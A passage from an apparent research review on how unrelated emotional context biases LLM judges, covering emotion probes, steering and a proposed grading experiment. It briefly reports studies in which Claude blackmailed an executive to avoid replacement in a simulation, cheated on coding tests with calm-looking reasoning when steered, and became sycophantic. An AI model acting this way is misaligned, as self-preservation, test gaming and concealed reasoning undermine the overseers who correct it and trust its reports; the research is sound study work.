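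|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | 30 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Date | 37 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Date | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | 32 | 57% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Ethnicity | 0 | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity | −3 | 46% |

Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date and still favoured the newer answer. They may have treated recency as a good reason to prefer an answer, in which case being aware of the date would not have led them to correct for it. They also often mentioned ethnicity, although it barely changed their choices overall. When judging stories, they almost never mentioned the date, but swapping it still moved their choices by about 30 points.

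The prompt may partly explain the silence. It asked for a choice and then a brief reason why that answer was better, which invited a defence of the verdict rather than an account of what had influenced it. A direct question about bias might reveal more, but it can also fail. Yin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 review its own verdicts for bias and then judge again. On the pairs with invented citations, the review corrected 28 of Claude's 106 original errors, while the warning given in advance corrected 62.

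One of those pairs answered a question about what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. Claude had chosen the answer that cited the paper as evidence of a link with vaccination. Its review described the research as fraudulent, but called the verdict unbiased because that answer responded more directly to the question. Claude could also see its first verdict when it judged again, so anchoring may have made the verdict harder to change. Reviews like this still improved performance in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, so they can be useful even when their statements about bias are wrong.

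A warning could make a judge's explanations even less informative. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), which tests judges of software, notes that instructions can remove biased wording while leaving biased behaviour in place. A judge told to disregard an earlier score may write that it has done so and still give a lower grade. This bias can be detected only by comparing grades given with and without the earlier score.

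Even that comparison can miss an influence if it measures the wrong decision. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) found that models rated the same answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to the model itself instead of another model. But when asked to correct wrong answers, the 34 model versions in the matched comparison corrected all of them under both labels. These perfect scores left no room for a difference between the labels, so a developer who tested only corrections could have missed the effect on ratings.

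### Naming, declaring and ordering

Researchers often treat three different instructions as the same. Suppose a judge's prompt contains a programmer's message about a dog's death, followed by the code. A developer could add any of the following sentences.

| Instruction | Example | What the judge must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the source | "The earlier message about a dog's death may affect your grade." | Decide whether the message is relevant, and correct for it if not |
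| Declaring it irrelevant | "The message about the dog has no bearing on the quality of the code." | Recognise any influence and correct for it |
| Ordering the judge to ignore it | "Ignore the message about the dog." | Find a way to grade as if the message were absent |

In their warning, Kapetanovic and colleagues implied that the metadata had no bearing on quality and told the judge to disregard it, but they didn't say that an earlier score tends to pull a new one towards it. Yin and colleagues did all three in some prompts. In their prompt about majority opinion, they named the tendency to conform, said that claims about what others prefer might be fabricated or irrelevant, and told the judge to ignore them. Lou and Sun's ignore instructions seem closest to an order alone.

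Camassa and Shiller came closest to only naming the source, since they told models where the earlier replies came from without telling them to ignore the replies. But their explanation also repeated the instruction to answer "USA", which could have helped on its own. In the slot machine example, the text gives the source of the number but doesn't mention that the number might affect the estimate. No published experiment appears to have compared the three instructions separately on a grading task.

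The instructions could fail for different reasons. Naming the source of an earlier score may not stop a judge from using it, since giving it some weight can be reasonable. Telling the judge that the score is random, which Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test, would remove that justification, so any remaining effect would clearly be an error. Naming a source of bias can also lead a judge to overcorrect if the instruction says which way the bias runs. A judge told that sad messages lower grades might add half a point to the code's grade even if the message had no effect on it. A plain order to ignore the context doesn't suggest which way to adjust the grade, but it also doesn't tell the judge what to correct.

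## Is it misattribution? What carries the influence inside a model

Whether a warning should remove a context effect depends on what causes the effect. If a sad story lowers the grade for a piece of code through something like a bad mood, a warning that names the story should help, as naming the source seemed to in the 1983 experiments. If the judge is continuing a pattern or comparing the code with earlier submissions, the warning may change nothing.

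Applied to a language model, the misattribution account makes four claims:

1. Persistence: the earlier material produces a state that lasts until the model gives the grade.
2. Use as information: the state changes the grade by serving as evidence about the answer.
3. Default use: this happens even if nothing in the input suggests that the state is relevant.
4. Discounting: the effect shrinks once the model recognises where the state came from.

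A "state" here is any pattern of internal activity that would have been different without the earlier material, so none of these claims requires a model to feel anything. Experiments have found that emotional text leaves detectable patterns inside models and that artificially adding similar patterns can change a model's choices. Nobody has shown that an unrelated story affects a grade through such a state, and most known context effects have simpler explanations.

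### A lasting state or repeated retrieval

When a language model processes a token, a mechanism called attention retrieves information from the tokens before it. A sad story could influence a later grade in two ways. Its emotional tone could remain active in the hidden states of all the following tokens, like a mood. Or the information about its tone could stay in the story's tokens and affect the grade only when attention retrieves it.

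Researchers look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something, such as an emotion, from a model's hidden states. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained probes on about 400,000 Reddit-style comments, each labelled as neutral or as one of six emotions. They had two small models reply to comments and tested whether a probe could identify the user's emotion from the hidden states during the reply. The emotion could be detected for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly.

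This resembles a lingering mood, but each reply was about the emotional comment. A reply to an angry user may stay soothing throughout, and the probe could be detecting that soothing tone. To show that an emotion persists like a mood, an experiment would have to change the subject after the comment. The labels, which came from a language model, are also imperfect. For example, the comment the paper uses to illustrate sadness is full of praise and exclamation marks.

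Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in more detail in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion, and averaged its internal activity over the stories for each one. They then subtracted the average for all emotions to get an "emotion vector", a direction in the model's activity associated with that emotion. The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. A message about the death of a dog activated the "sad" vector, and the "terrified" vector was more active when a user who felt great reported taking 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol than when the reported dose was 1,000 mg.

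Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors are mostly local, reflecting the emotion relevant to the current or next phrase. But some emotional information outlasted the words that evoked it. In one test, a user wrote that their marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In the model's later layers, the "happy" vector still differed between the two versions during the description of the party, and differed by a large amount just before the reply. However, the state of the marriage is relevant to advice about the party, so the model was right to take it into account. The test doesn't show that the same would happen with a sad story followed by unrelated code.

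The researchers also looked for an emotion signal that stays active whatever the conversation is about. They trained a probe on dialogues whose introductions gave a character an emotion, which the character then expressed, hid or had no reason to mention. In dialogues about neutral topics, the probe identified the emotion 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance. But when they ran the probe on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

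They suggest the model may instead retrieve an emotion through attention when the emotion is needed. Consistent with this, the vector for a person's emotion became active again when the text mentioned that person again. If judges work this way, a message about a dog's death might affect the grade more when the grading prompt mentions the dog's owner.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross reply in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) that the vectors represent the concepts of emotions, not emotional states. A human emotion lasts longer than a reflex and changes a person's attention, motivation and decision speed until the situation passes. In Claude, they write, there is "no sustained shift in how incoming information is weighted". They base this partly on the model performing the same fixed sequence of calculations for every token. This argument is weak, because the model's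 attention mechanism calculates the weight of each earlier token from the text, so the weights can change even though the sequence of calculations doesn't. Sofroniew and colleagues did not measure sustained shifts, so their results can't rule them out.

The misattribution account also requires only that a trace of the sad story be active while the model grades the code, not that the model have a full emotion. A more serious problem for the account is Goldenberg and Gross's point that emotional representations affect a model's output in the same way as any other feature of the context. If so, we don't need a separate theory of mood to explain the effects of emotional text.

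### A question can displace the state

Even if an earlier conversation leaves a lasting state, the grading request may disrupt it. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) found a similar disruption when they asked models to rate themselves. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models (1 to 27 billion parameters) and trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. After each reply, they asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9, for example how happy it was, and left the question and answer out of the continuing conversation.

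The rating question moved the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the user's real next message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved them just as far, so the rating question's emotional subject did not cause the shift. The probe scores at the start of two consecutive replies in the original conversation had a median correlation of 0.50. The score at the start of the answer to the rating question had a correlation of only 0.12 with the score at the start of the model's real next reply, which it wrote without seeing the question.

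If a grading prompt has a similar effect, little of a mood-like state would remain when the model gives its grade. This is uncertain because the models rated themselves rather than someone's code. A model could also use attention to recover the earlier emotion from the text, although Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence of this in the self-ratings.

They also steered the models, adding a chosen direction to the hidden states while a model runs, to test whether the internal states influence the ratings. Steering towards one end of a probe's scale instead of the other changed the ratings by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state. But a rating was often linked more closely to the probe for a different state than to the probe for its own. In the two smallest Llama models, where the researchers also steered in 20 random directions, only half of the probe directions had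 a larger effect than every random one. So an experimenter can't rely on a judge's rating of its own sadness to find out whether a sad story has affected the judge.

### From a state to a judgment

Researchers can also use steering to test whether an emotional state would change a judgment if the state did persist. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities, such as formatting data into tables or being trusted with something important, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They added an emotion vector to the model's activations while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point advantage turns an even choice into a preference of about 77% to 23%.

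The misattribution account depends on a link like this between an emotional state and an evaluation. But the researchers added the emotion vector to the description of the activity, which is more like making the activity sound blissful than putting the model in a good mood beforehand. A closer test would be to add the vector only during an earlier, unrelated conversation and then ask the model for a grade.

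Steering also affected how critical the model was of users' implausible claims. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, while subtracting them made it harsher. But whether an emotion is positive or negative doesn't always predict its effect. In a simulated company where Claude could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced the rate of blackmail. Adding "desperate" raised it from 22% to 72% in one version of the scenario.

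In the experiments described earlier, Tak and colleagues, including Norbert Schwarz of the 1983 studies, compared steering a model towards an emotion with telling it to feel that emotion. Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when told to feel afraid. Steering it towards fear also made it gamble less than usual, but it still responded to better odds. Sadness makes people less averse to gambles with unknown odds, and steering towards sadness had the same effect on the model, while telling it to feel sad slightly increased its aversion. The model's written reasoning also sounded frightened after steering towards fear, but stayed calm when it was told to feel afraid.

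These results indicate that steering simulates incidental affect better than an instruction does, although some of its weaker effects did not match human behaviour. For example, angry people give less to welfare recipients, but steering the model towards anger made it give more.

An emotion added by steering has no source in the text, so it is the closest equivalent to a human mood with an unnoticed cause. A direct test of discounting would be to explain where the emotion came from and see whether its effect shrinks, but Tak and colleagues did not do this.

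### Do models use unrelated context by default?

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied whether models repeat their earlier behaviour in a conversation. They looked at three behaviours: refusing a request, agreeing with the user out of sycophancy, and giving a false answer. For each behaviour, they added two probabilities:

repetition score = P(behaviour now | behaviour last time) + P(no behaviour now | no behaviour last time)

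On SORRY-Bench, a set of dangerous requests, three open-weight models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and complied 67% of the time after complying. These two rates add up to a score of 1.57, where a score of 1 would mean the previous reply made no difference. The average score over six datasets was 1.31.

These scores probably exaggerate the influence of the conversation, because Simhi and colleagues arranged the questions so that neighbouring ones were similar. Two similar dangerous requests often both deserve a refusal, so the score would exceed 1 even if the model ignored its earlier replies. When they shuffled the questions, most of the repetition disappeared. They conclude that a change of topic weakens the influence of earlier replies, but shuffling would also have reduced the repetition if the similarity between neighbouring questions had caused it.

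In a better test, they kept the current question the same and compared the answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave after different earlier behaviour.

| Dataset | Average score of the three models, similar questions in sequence | Llama's score with the current question held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal: SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.17 |
| Refusal: Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy: user gives the correct answer | 1.33 | 1.20 |
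| Sycophancy: user gives a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| False answers: Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| False answers: TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.03 |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the second covers only one model and a selection of questions. Still, they suggest that refusals repeat in large part because the questions are similar, while sycophancy carries over more clearly from one reply to the next.

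Simhi and colleagues also describe a "geometric trap". They measured the angle between a model's average hidden state when it showed a behaviour and when it did not, and found that behaviours with larger angles were repeated more often. But when they shuffled the questions, most of the repetition disappeared while the angles stayed about the same, so a large angle alone can't keep a model repeating a behaviour.

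Other evidence also suggests that models don't use everything in their context by default. A memory about a houseplant did not change which news outlets models cited, and in Temkit's follow-up tests, a conversation of unrelated factual questions had much less effect than earlier verdicts. But the number on a slot machine did influence models' estimates of unrelated quantities. This may be because a number can serve as an estimate whatever it originally referred to, while a houseplant has no bearing on which news outlets to cite. Models may be most easily influenced by context that shares either the subject of the task or the form of the answer. This rule is narrower than Schwarz and Clore's principle that whatever comes to mind seems relevant.

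### Four rival explanations

At least four other mechanisms could produce a context effect. The table compares how each would affect a judge that grades code after reading an unrelated sad story.

| Explanation | Effect of the sad story | Effect of a happy story instead | Effect of naming the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | Lower grade | Higher grade | The effect shrinks |
| Pattern continuation | Little, unless the story contains something like a verdict | Little, for the same reason | Little, unless the explanation interrupts the pattern |
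| Shifted standard of comparison | Little, because the story is not comparable with code | Little, for the same reason | Little, because the model still lacks its original standard |
| Inference that the context is meant to matter | Depends on what the story implies about the task | Depends on the story's meaning, so it may match the sad story's effect | Little, unless the warning also declares the story irrelevant |
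| General distraction | More erratic grades | About the same as a sad story of similar length | Little, or slightly worse because of the extra text |

Only misattribution predicts that unrelated happy and sad stories will shift the grade in opposite directions. Warning the model about the source of the influence is less useful for telling the explanations apart, because the warning can also interrupt a pattern or imply that the context is irrelevant.

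Models trained to predict text learn to continue patterns, so an eleventh rejection is likely after ten. This explains assimilation, as when models kept answering "EU" after prewritten replies, but it doesn't explain contrast.

A shifted standard explains contrast better. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate, from −50 to +50, how winning or losing up to £12 would feel. They fitted curves in which the strength of the rating is proportional to the amount raised to a power ρ. Doubling the amount doubles the rating if ρ is 1, but increases it by only 15% if ρ is 0.2.

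For the two models tested in every condition, ρ was about 0.16 to 0.20 when the model rated each amount in a separate prompt. It rose to 0.34 to 0.56 when the model could see its earlier ratings, and to 0.87 to 0.98 when it rated all the amounts together. The other amounts and ratings apparently gave the models a scale for comparison. So earlier ratings can change later ones without any change of mood, although here the earlier ratings were useful context.

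A model may also infer that the context is there for a reason. People usually have a reason for telling an assistant how they feel, and a model trained on human conversation could learn to treat such details as relevant. This would explain why the meaning of an emotion often matters more than whether it is positive or negative. Saim and Jiang found that remorse raised ratings of moral acceptability and relief lowered them. Li and colleagues found that both joy and loneliness made models less likely to blame the user in Reddit disputes. Shin and colleagues found that distress made models more supportive of risky plans, whereas under misattribution a bad mood should have made the plans look worse. Tact could also explain the last two results.

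There is less evidence for distraction as a general explanation. *TEMPER* (2026) compares four models' hidden states for 900 quantitative problems and several rewritten versions of them. Hidden states for the emotional versions were three to four times as far from those for the originals as hidden states for neutral or paraphrased versions were. This is unsurprising, because the emotional words were part of the problem. Distraction would also cause more errors in both directions, so it can't easily explain why an earlier failing score lowered the average grade for most judges.

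The length of the context doesn't seem to be the main problem either. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed conversations in which users had revealed a task to a model over several messages, with all the model's earlier replies changed to "Acknowledged". This raised the model's final score by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with this short replacement and 0.068 with the word repeated to match the length of the original reply, so it was the content of the earlier replies that had lowered the scores.

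The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Most replacements had no effect, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one improved the result. Some of these conversations might have improved if simply rerun, though in a check with one model, replacing replies helped more than rerunning did. Since the effect came from particular replies, it looks more like a response to misleading text than a general mood. However, the replies were about the task, so they may have contained wrong assumptions that the model later built on.

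### A source that stays in the input

The biggest difference between a model and a person in a bad mood is that the source of the influence remains in the model's input. A teacher may still be irritable in the afternoon without thinking of the morning's quarrel, and nobody can undo the quarrel. But a developer can completely remove a sad story's influence on a judge model by deleting the story from the input and running the judge again. If misattribution requires overlooking the source of a feeling, it is hard to see how a model could misattribute the influence of text it is still processing.

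But a person or model can have information about an influence without discounting it. The students in the 1983 telephone interviews could presumably see the rain, but on Schwarz and Clore's account they did not discount its influence until the interviewer mentioned the weather. A model could similarly process every word of a sad story without identifying it as the reason for a lower grade. Attention retrieves information that helps predict the next token, and this does not require the model to determine which passage influenced the result or whether it should have.

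Some influences also leave no visible sign for a model to notice. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude coding tests that it could pass only by cheating. Across seven tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% when they subtracted the "desperate" vector to about 70% when they added it. In one example with the vector added, Claude cheated while its written reasoning read as calm, with no signs of desperation.

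Recognising the source of an influence is not always enough to correct for it. One model's reasoning identified the earlier "EU" replies as mistakes, but the model then gave the same answer again. People can also fail to correct for an influence they recognise, so this doesn't distinguish models from people.

Separating availability from recognition makes the misattribution account harder to test. If a warning removes an effect, a defender can say that the model hadn't recognised the source until then, and if the warning fails, that the model still hasn't recognised it. Neither result would count against the account unless researchers can measure recognition independently. Asking the model is not a good enough measure, because judges' explanations often leave out the labels that changed their verdicts.

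## How to design a test for context effects

The experiment proposed here places an unrelated emotional conversation before a grading task and varies whether the judge receives a warning about the conversation. Nobody has run the experiment, and the grades in its worked example are invented. It uses the software company's judge, which in this version grades code from 0 to 10 for production readiness.

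### Contexts and warnings

The judge grades each piece of code in four contexts: with no earlier conversation, and after a neutral, a positive and a negative story. The stories come in sets of three about the same subject. In one set, an office manager writes about a dog that needs an operation. The dog recovers in the positive story and dies in the negative one, and in the neutral one the clinic moves the appointment to Thursday. All three are the same length, and none mentions code. The office manager didn't write the code and will not see the grade, so there is no reason to soften the grade out of tact. The same one-word reply, "Acknowledged", follows every story, because a sympathetic reply would add emotion to the context.

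The neutral story is necessary because almost any added text can move a score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied how scores change when a developer replaces a judge with a newer version of the same model. They gave both versions research proposals to score, along with packets of facts about the proposals. As a control, they used packets with the same format but irrelevant facts. The irrelevant packets narrowed the gap between the two versions' scores by 0.11 to 0.17 standard deviations, slightly more than the relevant packets did. Zhang and Yang write that they would have overclaimed three of their effects without such controls.

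The experiment crosses the four contexts with three versions of a sentence that appears just before the code.

| Condition | Sentence before the code |
|---|---|
| No warning | "The code starts below this line. Please give it a grade from 0 to 10." |
| Source named | "The emotional tone of any conversation above this line may affect your grade." |
| Source named and declared irrelevant | The same sentence, followed by "That tone has no bearing on the quality of the code." |

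The word "any" means the judge can get the same warning when there is no story, which shows whether the warning itself raises or lowers grades. The sentence in the first row controls for the extra text. Neither warning gives the direction of the bias, because doing so could lead the judge to overcorrect. Combining the four contexts with the three sentences makes 12 conditions, and the judge grades every piece of code under all of them.

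### Choosing the code and checking the stories

The experimenter needs code of known quality, for example 300 pieces split evenly among clearly ready for production, clearly unready and borderline. Several experienced programmers grade the code beforehand, without seeing the stories or each other's grades.

An average over good and bad code can hide large effects. When Zhang and Yang replaced Gemma 3 with Gemma 4, the new judge was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter on average, but it was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. A sad story could also lower grades for weak code and raise them for strong code, so the experimenter should report each quality group separately. The same change of judge produced a larger average shift, 0.30, on a small set that the researchers assembled to include clearly sound and clearly flawed proposals,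 so most of the code should come from real submissions.

Code that already gets a 10 is unsuitable because a happy story can't raise its grade. Too much of it in the test would make the judge look sensitive only to sad stories. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked for a related problem, since texts near the top of their scale had more room to fall than to rise. The metadata with an earlier failing score still lowered grades by an average of 0.23 among texts with a baseline average between 3.0 and 4.5 out of 5, so the limited room to rise did not explain their result.

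To find borderline cases, the experimenter should run the judge several times in fresh chats and select code whose grades fall on both sides of the pass mark. Reading the code is a poor way to find them, as Temkit's ambiguous items showed. The baseline then needs a new batch of fresh runs, because some of the selected code will have looked borderline only by chance, and its grades will move back towards their usual level in the next batch with or without a story.

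A separate model can check that the stories have the intended valence. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), a study of what happens to messages as language models pass them on, gpt-oss-20b rated each text from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), and rated the intensity of five emotions from 0 to 5. The experimenter could keep only the sets in which the positive story scores at least 6, the negative at most 2 and the neutral about 4. People should check a sample of these ratings. The model must rate the stories outside the grading conversation, because asking the judge about a story's mood would draw its attention to the story and act as another warning.

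Test designers should also check that the stories don't accidentally give information about the code. Shin and colleagues checked their conversations this way and found emotional language in all of the distressed conversations and none of the others, with no differences in the key facts.

### A context that should change the grade

A judge that gives almost everything the same score would also show no effect of the stories. For example, Zhang and Yang found that Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each one.

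The experiment therefore needs a positive control, a condition in which a working judge must change its grades. In this condition, the neutral story comes with a message in which the company requires the code to run offline. Half of the code meets this requirement. A good judge should lower the grades of the other half only, whereas a judge that has become stricter overall will lower the grades of both halves.

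This control runs once with each of the three sentences, which brings the total to 15 conditions. If the judge reacts less to the requirement when the prompt contains a warning, the warning has made it disregard relevant information as well as the story's tone.

In real conversations, users often give relevant details before their final message. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, searched 670 commercial conversations and 7,463 conversations from a public dataset for details such as budgets, locations and corrections. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the public ones, the user had earlier given at least one kind of detail that was missing from the final message. A judge given only the final message would not have these details.

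### The valence effect and the discounting effect

The valence effect V is the difference between the average grades after positive and negative stories:

V = mean grade after positive stories − mean grade after negative stories

The discounting effect D is the amount by which a warning reduces V:

D = V(unnamed) − V(named)

V(named) is the valence effect under the stronger warning, in which the prompt names the source and declares it irrelevant. The grades below are invented.

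| | No warning | Source named | Named and declared irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 6.7 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Neutral story | 6.7 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Positive story | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Negative story | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| V | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| D | | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Naming the source cuts V from 0.6 to 0.3, so D is 0.3 and half of the bias remains. The average of the positive and negative grades also rises, from 6.5 to 6.85. Discounting doesn't explain 0.2 of this rise, because the warning also adds 0.2 when there is no story.

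Compared with the neutral story, the sad story lowered the grade by 0.5 without a warning and by 0.2 with one, while the happy story raised it by 0.1 in both cases. All of the discounting was therefore on the negative side, as in the 1983 mood experiments. V and D alone don't show which side the discounting was on.

In the last column, the bias has reversed, and the judge gives higher grades after sad stories. The average of the positive and negative grades is 6.9, exactly the grade without a story, so the average alone would suggest that the stronger warning had worked perfectly. D is also larger than for the weaker warning, which shows that a larger D isn't always better. Here, a D of 0.6 would mean the warning had removed the bias completely. Anything above 0.6 is overcorrection, and above 1.2 the new bias would be larger than the original.

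D is harder to measure than V because it is the difference between two valence effects, each with its own random error, so its variance is about twice as large. Detecting a D half the size of V therefore takes about eight times as many pieces of code, because halving the effect quadruples the number needed and doubling the variance doubles it again. Fewer are needed if the pieces that shift most without a warning also shift most with one.

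### The noise floor

The noise floor is how much a judge's grades change between identical calls. Only a larger change is evidence of a context effect.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common verdict. The order of the answers was random, so some of this variation was position bias. The pairs were also chosen to be close in quality, and both judges are now old, so an experimenter should measure the noise floor of their own judge instead of using this figure.

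The 13.6% is also lower than the rate at which two single runs disagree. If a judge gives the minority verdict with probability p and there are only two possible verdicts, two runs disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

For p = 0.136, an experimenter who ran such a pair once with a story and once without would see the verdict change 23.5% of the time even if the story had no effect.

Taking the majority of several runs reduces noise but doesn't eliminate it. If a judge answers "yes" to an item 60% of the time, the majority answers from two batches of 11 runs will still differ 37% of the time. Temkit's figure of 15.3% flipped verdicts compares the most common answers from two batches of ten runs, so the 13.6% isn't the right noise floor for it either. To get the matching noise floor, you would run each item in two fresh batches of ten and count how often their most common answers differ.

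Random variation in verdicts can also look like a context effect. Temkit found a correlation of 0.47 between how uncertain a model's verdicts were without a conversation history and how far they moved when one was added. Part of this correlation would appear even if the history had no effect, because verdicts on uncertain items vary more by chance. An item that always gets a "no" won't change between two batches of ten verdicts, but if an item has an even chance of either verdict, its share of "yes" verdicts will differ between batches by an average of about 18 percentage points.

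Developers can lower a setting called temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely token at each step. This cut the average share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A temperature of zero can also hide a context effect. If a sad story lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 60%, the most likely answer is still "yes". The experiment should use the same temperature that the company uses.

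Repeated scores for one answer also varied in the same study, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a ten-point scale. The difference between two single scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.85, which is larger than the invented valence effect of 0.6. Averaging ten runs in each condition reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.27.

Zhang and Yang's results show how much the noise floor can change the interpretation. When they replaced the judge with a new version, the top 30% of proposals by score changed by a similar amount for Qwen (37%) and Gemma (39%). But they also had the same version score everything twice, which showed that the new version accounted for only 12 percentage points of the change for Qwen, compared with 35 for Gemma.

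### Count the code, not the calls

Scoring the same piece of code more often gives a better estimate of how a story affects that piece, but no information about other code. The sample size therefore depends mainly on the number of pieces of code, and a large number of calls can make the results look more precise than they are.

AMEL illustrates the difference. Temkit's 8,387 cells came from only 63 items, about 133 per item. Results for the same item tend to be similar, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how similar. In AMEL it was 0.066, which means that differences between items accounted for 6.6% of the variation in the shifts. With n results in total and m per item, the effective sample size is

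n / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC) = 8,387 / (1 + 132 × 0.066) ≈ 865

Temkit gives an effective sample size of about 870, presumably from unrounded figures, so the 8,387 results contain about as much information as 870 independent ones. More results for the same 63 items would barely help, because the effective size could never exceed 63 / 0.066, or about 955. Spreading the 8,387 results over 126 items would raise the effective size to about 1,570.

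Even an effective size of 870 is too high for a conclusion about judges in general. The ICC for models was only 0.026, but there were 12 models with about 700 results each. If we treat those models as a sample of all judges and include both sources of similarity, the effective size falls to about 300. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) avoids this problem by treating the models as a deliberate selection, not a random sample, so its conclusions apply only to those models. This approach suits a company that wants to test the judge it uses.

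Kapetanovic and colleagues made 8,000 calls to Claude-4.5-Sonnet in each condition, but on only 20 texts. They estimated their uncertainty by resampling the texts rather than the calls. The 95% interval for the drop in Claude's grades runs from 0.25 to 1.14 points, which is wide despite the thousands of calls.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different outputs for the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated calls reduces only the prediction noise. For the valence effect, the two combine as follows:

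standard error of V = √[(τ² + 2σ²/R) / N]

N is the number of pieces of code, and R is the number of runs per condition. The prediction noise σ is the standard deviation of repeated grades for the same code, and τ is the standard deviation of the true valence effect across pieces of code. The table uses the measured σ of 0.6 and an assumed τ of 0.5, which would have to be replaced with an estimate from a pilot study.

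| Pieces of code | Runs per condition | Calls needed for V | Standard error of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 120 | 0.127 |
| 60 | 10 | 1,200 | 0.073 |
| 300 | 2 | 1,200 | 0.045 |
| 60 | 50 | 6,000 | 0.066 |
| 300 | 10 | 6,000 | 0.033 |

With 60 pieces of code, going from ten runs to 50 adds 4,800 calls, for a total of 6,000, and barely improves the estimate. Spreading those 6,000 calls over 300 pieces instead halves the standard error. However, adding code costs more than adding calls because programmers have to grade the new code first.

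The formula leaves out differences in quality between pieces of code, because the experiment compares each piece with itself. In Wang's example of two models compared on a programming test with 164 questions, this kind of pairing, combined with averaging over runs, reduces the difference in scores needed for statistical significance from about 11 percentage points to typically two to four.

The stories, like the pieces of code, are a sample of those that could have been used. If the same sad story came before all 300 pieces of code, the experiment would measure the effect of that story, and adding more code would not show whether other sad stories had the same effect. Messing makes this argument about prompt wording and the choice of judge, whose contribution to the error does not shrink as the number of items grows. Giving each piece of code its own set of stories, which a language model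 can write, solves the problem because differences between stories then become part of τ and average out as N increases.

Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark also shows that repeating calls can add little precision. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and repeating each call eight times would cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

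The proposed experiment tests 300 pieces of code in 15 conditions with ten runs each, which takes 45,000 calls per judge. AMEL used about twice that many in total for 12 models. Five runs would halve the number of calls and raise the standard error of V only from 0.033 to 0.036.

### Showing that there is no effect

A non-significant result doesn't show that context has no effect. In AMEL's control with unrelated factual questions, GPT-4.1 Nano's verdicts on 21 items shifted by five percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.20). But this shift is about as large as the average across AMEL, 5.4 points. The 90% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from about −11 to +2 points, so the unrelated questions may have had no effect or a fairly large one.

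To support a claim of no effect, the experimenter needs an equivalence test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains a common version called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". The experimenter chooses the smallest effect that would matter, called the margin. One test checks whether the data rule out an effect at least that large in the positive direction, and the other does the same for the negative direction. Both succeed at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the negative and positive margins. Combined with an ordinary significance test, TOST can show that the effect is smaller than the margin, different from zero, both, or neither.

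| | 90% interval inside the margin | 90% interval not inside the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly different from zero | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter | There is an effect, and it may be large enough to matter |
| Not significantly different from zero | Any effect is too small to matter | The experiment can't tell |

The AMEL control belongs in the bottom right cell for any margin below 11 points.

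The margin should reflect how people will use the grades. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of three points on a 100-point scale for translation quality. This is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores, and the paper also justifies it by comparing it with agreement between human annotators. The software company could start from its pass mark. If 2% of submissions score less than 0.1 above the mark, a drop of 0.1 in every grade would wrongly reject those submissions, and the company can decide whether that is acceptable.

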